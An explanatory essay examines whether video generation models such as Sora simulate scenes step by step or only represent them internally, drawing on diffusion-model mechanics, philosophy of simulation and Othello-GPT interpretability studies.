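# Whether video generation models are world simulators that run forward simulations

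## What did OpenAI claim, and how does a video model make a clip?

Video generation models are neural networks that produce short video clips, usually from a written description. Since 2024, several of the companies that build them have called them world simulators or steps towards world simulators. The philosopher Raphaël Millière distinguishes two senses of this phrase. In the strong sense, the model steps a representation of the scene forward in time and bases its frames on the result. In the weak sense, it only has internal representations of the scene that shape its output. Both senses concern what happens inside the network, so whether these models are world simulators depends partly on how they make a clip.

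The best-known statement of the claim is *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its video model Sora, which could produce up to a minute of high-definition video. OpenAI concluded that scaling up video models is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Under the heading "Emerging simulation capabilities", it also claimed that Sora could already simulate some aspects of people, animals and environments.

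In some of the example clips, the camera moved and turned while people and objects kept their proper places in three-dimensional space. In others, a person or animal passed behind something or left the frame, then came back looking the same. Psychologists call the understanding that things still exist when out of sight "object permanence". A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks in it. When a prompt mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora generated footage of the game world while also controlling the player in a basic way. OpenAI attributed all this to scale, since its engineers had built in no explicit assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space.

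OpenAI hedged these claims and listed failures. Sora kept track of hidden objects "often, though not always", and only "sometimes" showed actions with lasting effects. It got the physics of shattering glass wrong. Food did not always change when someone ate it, long clips became incoherent, and objects appeared from nowhere.

OpenAI described its evaluation as qualitative and left out the details of the model. Every example is something a viewer can see in the finished video, and several kinds of computation could produce it. A bite mark in a burger may persist because the network keeps a record of the burger's condition and updates it, or because the network has learned that a burger looks much the same from one frame to the next.

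OpenAI repeated the claim in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), which announced a successor with "more advanced world simulation capabilities". The Sora team wrote that in earlier models a basketball might teleport to the hoop after a missed shot, whereas in Sora 2 it rebounds off the backboard. The team added that many of Sora 2's mistakes look like mistakes of an "internal agent" that the model implicitly models, such as a player who misses. Bill Peebles, then the head of the Sora team, went further in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He argued that a language model has to develop an internal representation of how the world functions to predict the next token, and continued, "You need to simulate things." He said video is analogous. His remark about internal representation describes the weak sense and his remark about needing to simulate sounds like the strong one, but he offered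 no argument for the step between them.

Other laboratories use similar language. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) defines a world model as a system that represents an environment internally and uses that representation to simulate what will happen there, which is close to the strong sense. According to Pulse 2.0's *Google Unveils Gemini Omni*, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that Google's video model Gemini Omni "reasons about what should happen next".

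The most explicit version comes from Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey whose authors include members of the team behind Kling, a video model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. They treat a video generator as two components. An implicit world model takes the current state of the scene, S_t, and any inputs, I_t, to the next state:

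S_{t+1} = F(S_t, I_t)

A renderer then turns that state into a frame, V_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1}). A network that worked this way would be a simulator in the strong sense. But Yue and colleagues concede that in practice the state is implicit and the network is a single mapping from inputs to video. Their equations are a way of thinking about video models, and whether any trained network contains something that works like F is still an empirical question.

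OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and a spokesperson said that the research team would continue "to focus on world simulation research to advance robotics", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The product ended on April 26, 2026. The Sora 2 models stayed available to software developers until September 24, when OpenAI shut them down without a direct replacement, according to a notice in its *Video generation with Sora*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a film-technology startup that Peebles had founded with the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, but the parties had not settled terms. Google's current models include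 Gemini Omni Flash, released in May 2026, and Google DeepMind's interactive *Genie 4*.

### From noise to a finished clip

Sora was a diffusion transformer, and most of its competitors are too, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with Peebles. Such a model makes a video by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time.

The main network in a video model works on compressed video rather than pixels. Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, comes to about 332 million numbers. Developers therefore first train a compression network, in which an encoder turns a clip into a much smaller array of numbers called latents and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. OpenAI said that Sora's encoder shrinks video in both space and time, but gave no compression ratios. If an encoder shrank the five-second clip by a factor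 of 4 in time and 8 in each spatial direction, and stored 16 numbers at each remaining position, the result would be about 6.9 million numbers. Each time step in the latents would then cover four frames of video, so the main network would never handle single frames.

The next stage divides the latents into spacetime patches. Each patch is a small block that covers a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. A video model processes patches much as a language model processes tokens, which are word fragments. If each patch covers two by two latent positions in a single time slice, the example clip contains 108,000 patches.

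The patches go into a transformer, a network of stacked layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each patch use information from other patches, and further computation then updates each patch separately. In the original design, every patch can use information from every other patch, at any position and time in the clip, and Peebles credits this for Sora's object permanence. A patch that shows a dog emerging from behind a tree can use patches from before the dog disappeared, as well as patches from later in the clip. Full attention takes a lot of computation because 108,000 patches form more than 11 billion pairs, so some designs reduce the work by attending over space and time separately.

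The transformer learns by repairing damaged clips. In flow matching, a common current form of the method, the training program takes the latents of a real clip, x_1, and an array of random noise of the same size, x_0. It mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

x_s = (1 - s)x_0 + s x_1

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, x_0, and at s = 1 it is the clean clip, x_1. Some papers swap the labels and call the clean clip x_0. The network receives x_s, the value of s and the caption. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the network predicts x_1 - x_0, the direction from the noise to the clip. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

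For example, suppose a single number has a noise value of -0.8 and a clean value of 0.4. At s = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (-0.8) + 0.25 × 0.4 = -0.5, and the correct prediction is 0.4 - (-0.8) = 1.2. The mixture and the prediction together give both the clean value, -0.5 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.4, and the noise, -0.5 - 0.25 × 1.2 = -0.8. So it matters little that accounts of the training target differ. OpenAI wrote that Sora predicts the clean patches and Peebles said that such models predict the noise, but for a known mixture containing some of each, either one determines the other.

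The network usually can't predict the answer exactly, because many clips could have produced the same noisy mixture. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, so the ideal prediction points to the average of all the clips that fit the caption, which is a blur. If the caption doesn't specify whether a ball rolls left or right, the blur contains both. As s rises, fewer clips fit the mixture, and the average sharpens into a single clip.

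To generate a new video, the program fills the array with fresh noise and asks the network for its prediction. It moves the array a short way in that direction, then repeats the procedure on the result. With K equal steps and a network prediction v, each step is

x_{s + 1/K} = x_s + v/K

Each pass is one denoising step. The video model Wan normally takes 48 steps, according to He et al. Distillation, which trains a second network to do several of the first network's steps in one, has cut that to 6 with competitive quality. Other distilled models generate a clip in a single step. After the last step, the decoder turns the latents into pixels.

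For Sora, OpenAI also used a GPT language model to expand short prompts into long, detailed captions before the video model started. If an expanded caption already includes the glass falling and breaking, the video model does not have to predict that outcome.

### Whole-clip and frame-by-frame generators

The procedure above generates all the frames together, and early and late frames influence each other throughout. A model that works like this is a whole-clip generator. Sora's ability to extend a video backward shows that such a model doesn't need to start at the beginning. OpenAI showed three clips with different openings and the same ending, which Sora made by starting from the final segment and generating what came before it.

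A frame-by-frame generator produces frames, or short blocks of frames, in order, and each depends only on those before it. Such models are also called autoregressive. In mathematical terms the probability of a whole video is a product, in which each factor is the probability of the next piece given all the earlier pieces:

p(x) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × p(x_3 | x_1, x_2) × …

Here the subscripts number the pieces of the video and are unrelated to noise. Runway's GWM-1 works this way, and a user can steer it while it runs by moving the camera or sending commands to a robot. A user can't do that with a whole-clip generator, because the ending already exists by the time there is anything to watch. But when a model generates frames in order, errors can build up, because each new frame inherits the flaws of the earlier ones. Peebles said this loss of quality over time was a big problem that whole-clip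 diffusion had fixed.

Many systems combine the two approaches. Some produce blocks of frames in order but make each block by denoising. According to OpenAI's developer guide, Sora 2 could also extend a finished video by up to 20 seconds at a time, to a maximum of 120 seconds, using the whole existing clip as context. Sora 2 therefore made a two-minute video one segment after another, in chronological order, even if it generated the frames within each segment together.

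### Three different orders

Words such as "step", "first" and "later" can refer to three different sequences in a video model. One is video time, the order of the frames in the finished clip. Another is the series of denoising steps that remove the noise. The third is the series of network layers that the patches pass through within each denoising step.

If a clip shows a ball rolling off a table in frame 30 and hitting the floor in frame 45, a whole-clip generator's draft includes both frames after the first denoising step, though both are still mostly noise. Each later step makes the whole clip clearer. Each denoising step needs the result of the previous one, and each layer needs the output of the layer below, but the model does not have to finish frame 30 before it starts frame 45. The number of denoising steps also does not depend on the number of frames, so distillation can cut Wan's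 steps from 48 to 6 without shortening the clip.

A frame-by-frame generator finishes the block that contains frame 30 before it starts a later block that contains frame 45. For each block, it may run a full set of denoising steps, and each step passes through all the layers. Only this kind of generator computes in the order of video time by design.

The word "rollout" makes it easy to confuse denoising steps with moments in a scene. It usually means a series of predictions about successive moments. But when describing distillation, He and colleagues use "teacher rollout" for a series of denoising steps, which make the clip cleaner without moving time forward in the scene.

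### Probes and interventions

A finished video doesn't show how the network produced it, so researchers also examine the network's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute while making the video. Their two main tools are probes and interventions.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some quantity from this activity. A researcher might generate a thousand clips from the prompt "a ball rolls across the floor" and record, for each one, whether the ball ends up going left or right and the activity of one layer at one denoising step. The probe trains on 800 of these records and then predicts the direction in the other 200. If left and right are equally common, random guessing would get about 100 correct, so a score of 190 would mean that the layer's activity contains information about the direction.

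Late in denoising, the ball's path is already clear in the draft, so a probe could succeed on a layer that only copies its input. Success at an early step is stronger evidence that the layer does more than copy, especially if a second probe given only the noisy draft does much worse. Even then, the network might not use the information the probe finds.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the representation. For a clip in which the ball would have gone right, the researcher changes the activity at the same layer and step, just enough to change the probe's output to "left". The remaining layers and denoising steps then run as usual. If the ball in the finished clip rolls left, the floor and light stay the same, and random changes of equal size have no such effect, then the representation helps to produce the video. That would be evidence for the weak sense but would not establish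 the strong one, because a network can represent a ball's direction without ever computing its position at one moment from its position the moment before.

Both methods require access to the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. OpenAI has not released Sora's weights, so outside researchers have had to look inside other video models.

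## What would it mean for a model to run a forward simulation?

*Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* (Millière, 2024), an essay published on the site Artificial Cognition soon after OpenAI announced Sora, gives two definitions of simulation. Under the strong definition, which Millière calls Sim1, a system simulates a scene if it steps a model of the scene's elements and dynamics forward in time and its output depends on the result. Under the weak definition, Sim2, the system only needs to have learned internal representations that mirror properties of the scene and causally shape its output. A common example of Sim2 is Othello-GPT, a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and keeps track of the board internally.

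The strong definition requires that a simulation runs and that the output depends on it. A program could meet the first condition but not the second if it ran a detailed simulation of a bouncing ball in the background while playing an old film of a ball on the screen. Deleting the simulation would change nothing the viewer sees.

### States, transitions and physics engines

The usual way to make this precise comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, explain, control theorists choose a set of variables that fully describe a system. They then write one equation for how those variables change and another for what an observer sees. For a video with numbered frames, the two equations are

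s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

o_t = g(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the scene at frame t, and a_t is any action from outside, such as a player pressing a button. The transition rule f gives the next state, and the rendering rule g turns a state into a picture, o_t. If the transition is random, f gives a probability for each possible next state. Yue and colleagues describe video generators with equations of the same form.

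The state usually has to contain more than a picture shows. A single frame of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, so the state needs the ball's velocity as well as its position. The state also has to include objects that are out of sight.

A rollout applies f repeatedly, computing s_1 from s_0, s_2 from s_1, and so on. The strong definition requires, first, that the system actually computes these states, each from the one before. Second, it requires that the system computes its output from them, so that changing s_3 would change the video from that point on.

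A text prompt doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. An action a_t affects the scene at one moment, and f determines what follows, but a caption can describe the whole clip, including how it ends. In an example from Wang, Chen and colleagues, a model may make an apple fall because it has captured the physics of the scene or because the fall was in the prompt.

A conventional physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, clearly meets both conditions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, says such an engine takes a list of objects and locations, computes updates over time and lets the user render views. In a typical engine, the list also includes each object's velocity, mass and shape. At each time step, the engine works out the forces on each object, adjusts the velocities and moves the objects. It then checks for overlaps, which it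 treats as collisions, and corrects the positions and velocities. The next step starts from the corrected list.

The engine draws each frame after updating its list of objects, and it can run without drawing anything. When a ball rolls behind a wall, the engine keeps updating the ball's position while it is hidden. If a programmer deletes the ball from the list at tick 30, it is missing from every later frame.

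A programmer can check all this by inspecting the engine's state. Most learned world models offer no similar access. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared the research literature with eight capabilities of traditional simulators. Of 163 papers that built a model, only 6 described a way to query the state of objects or the physical parameters while the model runs. They left out plain text-to-video models, which lacked the kind of controls they were looking for. Without such an interface, a claim of simulation is harder to check, but it could still be true, since a system could step a state forward without letting anyone read it.

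### Three ways to find a hidden ball

Different kinds of computation can produce the same video. For example, a ball starts at position 0 in frame 0 and moves right by 2 units per frame. A wall stands at position 10, and the ball bounces off it without losing speed. A screen hides everything between position 5 and the wall, so the ball disappears after frame 2. Where should the model draw the ball in frame 8?

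One method is to step through the frames. The state is the ball's position and velocity. The transition rule adds the velocity to the position, and if the result reaches or passes 10, it reflects the position about the wall and reverses the velocity. Eight applications of the rule give these states:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
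| Velocity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 |

The ball comes back into view at position 4, moving left.

A formula gives the same answer without the intermediate states. In 8 frames the ball travels 8 × 2 = 16 units. That is 6 units past the wall, and reflecting the extra distance gives 10 - 6 = 4. In general, for frame t,

x_t = 10 - |10 - 2t|

This takes the same small amount of work for frame 800 as for frame 8.

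The model could also rely on memory. If it has trained on many clips of balls rolling behind screens, it may have learned that a ball moving at this speed reappears from behind a screen of this width six frames after it vanishes. It can then draw the ball at the edge of the screen in frame 8 without working out where the ball was while it was hidden.

Only the first method is a rollout. The formula still uses the ball's speed and the wall's position, so a network that represented both and computed its answer from them would be a simulator in the weak sense. A network that relied on memory might represent much less.

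If someone moves the wall to position 13 and extends the screen to match, the ball should reappear at frame 11. A model that relies on memory may still bring it out at frame 8, unless it has seen similar clips. Stepping and the formula (with 13 in place of 10) both give frame 11, and they would agree for any wall position. So tests of the finished video can expose memorisation in this example, but they can't distinguish a rollout from a formula.

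Drawing the ball correctly in every frame also wouldn't show that a model runs a forward simulation. A network could apply the formula to frames 0 to 8 all at once and get the whole row of positions in the table without computing any of them from the one before. A whole-clip generator is well suited to this because it works on all the frames together.

### Fan, de Freitas and Millière on Sora

The best-known statement that Sora is a simulator came from Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, on the day OpenAI announced the model. TechFinitive's *What is Sora?* quotes his post, in which he called Sora "a data-driven physics engine" and wrote that the simulator learns rendering, "intuitive" physics and long-horizon reasoning through "some denoising and gradient maths". His main example was a clip of two pirate ships in a cup of coffee. He wrote that the simulator "instantiates two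 exquisite 3D assets", and pointed out that the ships avoid each other and the coffee foams around their hulls.

Fan also suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora on footage from Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. In a follow-up that Envisioning's *the simulation issue 040* reproduces, he clarified that Sora doesn't call that engine while it generates a video. He wrote that Sora instead learns a physics engine "implicitly in the neural parameters" from huge amounts of video.

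This could mean that the network's weights contain a transition rule that the network applies repeatedly while it makes a clip, which would satisfy the strong definition. Or it could mean that the weights contain enough regularities about moving objects to produce the clips a physics engine would produce, by whatever method. Fan's evidence doesn't show which is right, because all of it comes from finished videos. Training on game-engine footage, if Sora did, wouldn't show it either. A network can learn from a simulator's output, as it can from films of real balls, without learning to compute the motion the way the simulator does.

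In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "world-consistent" for what Fan noticed. A clip is world-consistent if at least one possible history of the world, obeying the assumed physical rules, could have produced all its frames. This differs from smooth motion between frames. If a room's layout changes between two visits, the clip can look smooth throughout and still match no possible history. A clip with a hard cut isn't smooth, but it can still be world-consistent. World consistency is a property of the clip, however the clip was made. Wu and colleagues note that every recorded video is world-consistent because real events produced it. A camera can therefore produce world-consistent clips without simulating anything.

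The machine-learning researcher Nando de Freitas defended Fan's view with a more general argument. A neural network has a finite size, so it can't store what happens in every situation. He argued that to predict well in any situation, the network has to learn internal models, including intuitive laws of physics.

The ball example supports part of this argument. With 100 possible speeds, 100 wall positions and 100 frames, there are a million answers to memorise. A single formula, x_t = w - |w - vt|, covers all of them for speed v and wall position w, so training a network with limited capacity should favour something like it. The formula is an internal model, but it gives the ball's position at any frame directly, without a rollout. The argument therefore supports the weak sense. To support the strong sense, it needs the further premise that no compact method without steps would predict well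 enough. That may be true of some scenes, such as a crowded pool table where each collision depends on the last, but de Freitas's argument doesn't establish it for video in general. The argument also assumes that the model predicts well in any situation, and Sora did not.

Millière reached the opposite conclusion from Fan about the strong sense. He described Sora as predicting from previous tokens, and said it doesn't run a simulation of the scene and then base its output on the result.

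His description of Sora isn't quite right. OpenAI described Sora as a diffusion model, so each denoising step starts from a rougher draft of the whole clip, not from an earlier moment in the scene. The phrase "previous tokens" fits a language model, which produces text from left to right, or a video generator that works frame by frame.

If anything, the usual procedure for a whole-clip generator like Sora is further from a rollout than Millière's account suggests, because it never finishes one frame before starting the next. Wu and colleagues treat sampling a whole clip from a prompt and rolling out a transition model as different operations. Wang, Chen and colleagues go further, writing that attending to later frames as well as earlier ones makes video models lose the ability to perform causal inference along a sequence.

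These points concern the procedure around the network, but a rollout could also take place inside it. One layer might compute the ball's state at frame 3, the next layer its state at frame 4, and so on, with the final layers using the results to draw every frame. Attention in both directions lets information flow from later frames to earlier ones, but it wouldn't prevent this chain of computation. The design shows that nobody built a rollout into the network, but training may have produced one anyway.

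Even if Sora did predict from previous tokens, Millière's conclusion wouldn't follow, because simulation is one way to make predictions. For example, a program could read a ball's position and velocity from the last few frames, run a physics engine forward by one frame and draw the result. It would be predicting from previous frames by simulating. Some researchers go further and argue that repeated prediction already is simulation. Millière's argument is a good reason to reject the idea that Sora has a separate simulation stage, like a game engine that runs before anything is drawn, but it doesn't rule out a simulation within the network's ordinary computation.

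### Simulation in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science were debating the definition of simulation long before video models existed, mostly with scientific computing in mind. The narrowest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) is that a computer simulation is a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. This definition is close to Millière's strong sense.

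Hartmann (1996), in *The World as a Process*, defined simulation more broadly, as the imitation of one process by another process. By "process" he meant a system whose state changes in time. Stepping the ball from frame to frame qualifies, because the computer passes through a series of states that matches the ball's. Using the formula once, for frame 8 alone, doesn't seem to qualify, because the computer produces only one state. If the program applies the formula to frame 0, then frame 1, then frame 2, the computer does pass through a matching series. Hartmann's definition seems to include this case, but the strong sense excludes it because the program doesn't calculate any state from the one before it.

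In 1990, Paul Humphreys defined computer simulation differently, as any computer-implemented method for exploring mathematical models "where analytic methods are unavailable", meaning that nobody can solve the equations with a formula. This definition captures why scientists simulate storms and galaxies, but applied strictly, it excludes stepping the ball, because a formula for the ball's position exists. Hartmann objected that simulations can be useful even when such a formula is available, for instance to show a process on a screen, and that the definition didn't require the model to describe change over time.

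Humphreys later revised his account, and his 2004 definition requires a concrete computing device that produces solutions to a computational model "via a temporal process". The model must also correctly represent its target. Denoising easily meets the first requirement, because all computation takes time, though its steps don't correspond to moments in the scene. The second requirement is much harder for a video model to meet, because under this definition a system that gets breaking glass wrong isn't simulating breaking glass.

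Ramón Alvarado's 2023 definition, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drops this requirement. He treats simulations as instruments, and an instrument that does its job badly is still the same kind of instrument. His definition seems better suited to the present question, because a game engine with gravity set to half its real value still steps a state forward and draws the result. Millière's strong sense likewise concerns how a system produces its output, so bad physics in a video may show that the simulation was poor, but doesn't by itself show that no simulation ran.

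### Hidden steps, large steps and learned rules

The strong definition leaves open whether the steps have to be explicit. In a physics engine, f is a piece of code that the program calls at each tick. A neural network might have no such part. If eight successive layers each moved the ball forward by one frame, using different weights in each layer, no single component would be f. But the network would still compute eight states, each from the last, and draw the ball from the result, so it seems reasonable to count this as a rollout. To confirm it, one could reverse the ball's velocity in the layer for frame 3 and check whether the states in the later layers, and then the video, change as the transition rule predicts.

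In a LessWrong entry, Gunnar_Zarncke relaxes the definition further, suggesting that a simulation need not go step by step as long as it captures how a process develops well enough to predict the outcome. This matches how people often talk about one mind "simulating" another, but it would also make the formula for the ball a simulation and remove most of the difference between the strong and weak senses. Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Simulation* instead distinguishes simulation from simply computing the solution to a set of equations. According to the entry, a simulation "produces a synthetic history" of the process, starting from initial conditions and playing through events.

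A second open question is how large the steps may be. Physics engines take steps that are too large to be exact. Suppose a stone falls from rest, speeding up by 10 metres per second every second. After 0.3 seconds it has fallen 0.45 metres. An engine that updates the velocity and then the position every 0.1 seconds gets 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 metres. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it gets 0.465 metres. The calculation with smaller steps is more accurate, but both are rollouts.

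Larger steps can also be exact. A rule that moves the hidden ball two frames at a time takes it through positions 0, 4, 8, 8 and 4, in four steps. A four-frame rule needs only two steps, from 0 to 8 and from 8 to 4, with the bounce inside the second. Four-frame steps are plausible for a video model, since its compressed video may store four frames in each time slice. A rule that covers all eight frames goes from 0 to 4 in one step, which makes it the same as the formula.

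So there is no sharp boundary between a rollout and a shortcut. The most natural requirement for simulation is that the system computes at least one intermediate state and that the final result depends on it. A network that computes the ball's state at frame 4 and uses it to find the state at frame 8 is simulating, though only coarsely. The claim that a network is simulating becomes stronger as it uses more intermediate states.

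The transition rule f can be learned, since the definition doesn't require a programmer to write it or require it to be a law of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes agent-based simulations, in which individuals follow simple local rules and no overall equation governs them. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, the individuals occupy squares on a chessboard and have preferences about the colour of their neighbours. Some learned systems also clearly step a state forward. In a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which Wang, Deng and colleagues describe, one network compresses what an agent sees into a compact state and another predicts the next state. A controller then learns to act inside the resulting imagined environment. The transition rule came entirely from data, and the system applies it step by step because its designers built it that way.

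Wang, Deng and colleagues nevertheless distinguish current world models from true simulators. They call the models "conditional-distribution samplers rather than physical-evolution solvers" because the models learn which visual patterns tend to follow which others instead of the laws behind them. This is a reason to doubt that the models will work in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't decide whether they run simulations in Millière's strong sense. A transition rule that involves chance is a conditional distribution, because it assigns a probability to each possible next state given the present one. A program that draws a next state from that distribution, then repeats the step from the result, is both a sampler and a simulator. Simulation in the strong sense depends on whether the network draws states of the scene one after another in this way or draws the finished clip without them.

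## What does Othello-GPT show about prediction without search?

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, trained only on lists of moves, that predicts legal Othello moves and keeps track of the board. Programs that play board games well usually search, meaning they work out positions that could follow from a move before choosing it. Othello-GPT needs no search for its task, so it seems to meet the weak sense of simulation but not the strong one. But it has to work out the present board from the moves so far, and one way to do that is a rollout.

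Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8 by 8 board. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. The new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. For example, Black can open at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black disc on E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C4, the black disc on D4 turns white. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show the colour of the disc on a square.

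### The original experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network whose vocabulary was the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The input didn't show which squares were neighbours or what the rules were. One version trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. When each network was given the openings of new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic version and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

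To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Next, they trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity values, got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of their own got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

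They also tested whether the network used this board. In each of 1,000 interventions, they changed the activity from the middle layers onward until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

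The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with a hidden layer can do some computation itself, so it may have worked out the board instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by finding a form of the board that linear probes can read. When they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black, white and empty.

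The labels matter because "mine" means black when Black is about to move and white when White is. The disc on D5 can therefore stay black while its label alternates between "mine" and "yours" with each turn. A weighted sum can't convert these labels into black and white, which explains why the earlier linear probes failed.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could intervene just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the network's activity. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average was 0.02.

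Many discs keep their original colour, so some of the board is easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that never flips a disc. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network's record of the board includes most of the effects of flips.

These results show simulation in the weak sense. The network has learned a representation that mirrors the board, and changing that representation changes the output in line with the rules of Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats Othello-GPT as a network that tracks a changing state rather than storing fixed facts.

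### Why legal moves need no search

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, describe a game like Othello with two functions. An update rule, U, takes a move and a board to the next board. A validation rule, V, takes a board to the set of legal moves. If B_t is the board after move m_t, then

B_t = U(m_t, B_{t-1})

legal moves = V(B_t)

U is the game's transition rule. V uses only the present board, so a program that already has the board can output a legal move without computing any future board.

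In Othello-GPT's synthetic games, every legal move is equally likely, so if there are ten legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 10%. Look-ahead couldn't improve on that, so the network's success without search is unsurprising. A player who wants to win, however, has good reason to apply U to moves that nobody has made yet, because a move that captures many discs now may give away a corner later. Othello-GPT's success is therefore little evidence of what networks do when search would help, as in choosing strong chess moves.

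The championship version is a slightly better test for search, because expert players look ahead. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a predicted move. In the synthetic version, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal, but in the championship version many others mattered too. This could reflect a judgment of the whole present board without any representation of future boards, which Li and colleagues did not probe for.

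The evidence from Othello-GPT concerns tracking the present state, which is a different task from simulating future states. Tracking means working out the current state from known events, while simulating the future means computing states beyond the last known event and using them to decide what to output now.

### Does the network replay the game?

Tracking the board can also involve a rollout. The obvious way to compute the board after 40 moves is to start from the opening position and apply U 40 times. A network that did this and then predicted the next move from the result would satisfy the strong definition, although its simulation would stop at the present. Whether Othello-GPT is a good contrast to simulation therefore depends on how it computes the board.

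Othello-GPT can't replay the game one move at a time, because it has only eight layers. A transformer processes all the moves in the list together, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose the board after move 20 is complete at layer 5. The board after move 21 could then be complete at layer 6 at the earliest, the board after move 22 at layer 7, and the board after move 23 at layer 8, the last layer. Nanda and colleagues note that repeated updating would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

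This argument doesn't rule out larger steps. If each layer handled seven or eight moves at once, eight layers would be enough for a whole game, and the network would still compute some boards from earlier ones.

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, proposed that the network instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. They traced one such rule through the first two layers. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". When B4 or C4 is actually "mine", this shift is in the wrong direction, and later layers correct it.

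Local rules can replace step-by-step updating because a disc belongs to whoever placed or flipped it last. To find the owner of D4, the network needs only the most recent move that changed it. Determining exactly whether a move flipped D4 would require the colours of other discs at that moment, and so the whole history. But a rule can often predict the answer from which squares are occupied. Occupancy is easy to compute because an occupied square outside the centre must appear in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe can already tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention operation. Hundreds of local rules can run at the same time, and the network can add up their predictions without computing the full board after any earlier move.

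The evidence for local rules is strongest for the later stage, in which the network works out the legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found that individual neurons in three of the later layers identify about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted short decision rules to the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, and the rules described 913 of them well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. This lowered the probability of the move by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made it legal and 0.031 when another pattern did, excluding squares near the centre. The neurons matter, but the modest effect suggests that the network also has other ways to find legal moves.

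These neurons mostly carry out V, but whether the network performs a rollout depends on how it carries out U, and the evidence there is weaker. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm, and called the collection of local rules their best guess. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested a version of the local-rules account in which particular neurons flip discs along particular lines. For each move, he kept only the neurons that were relevant under his rules. The network then flipped discs no more accurately than with all the neurons in a layer switched off, except in later layers, where the rules kept many neurons. He considered this mild evidence against the local-rules account, but warned that he had tested only one family of rules and might have made a programming error.

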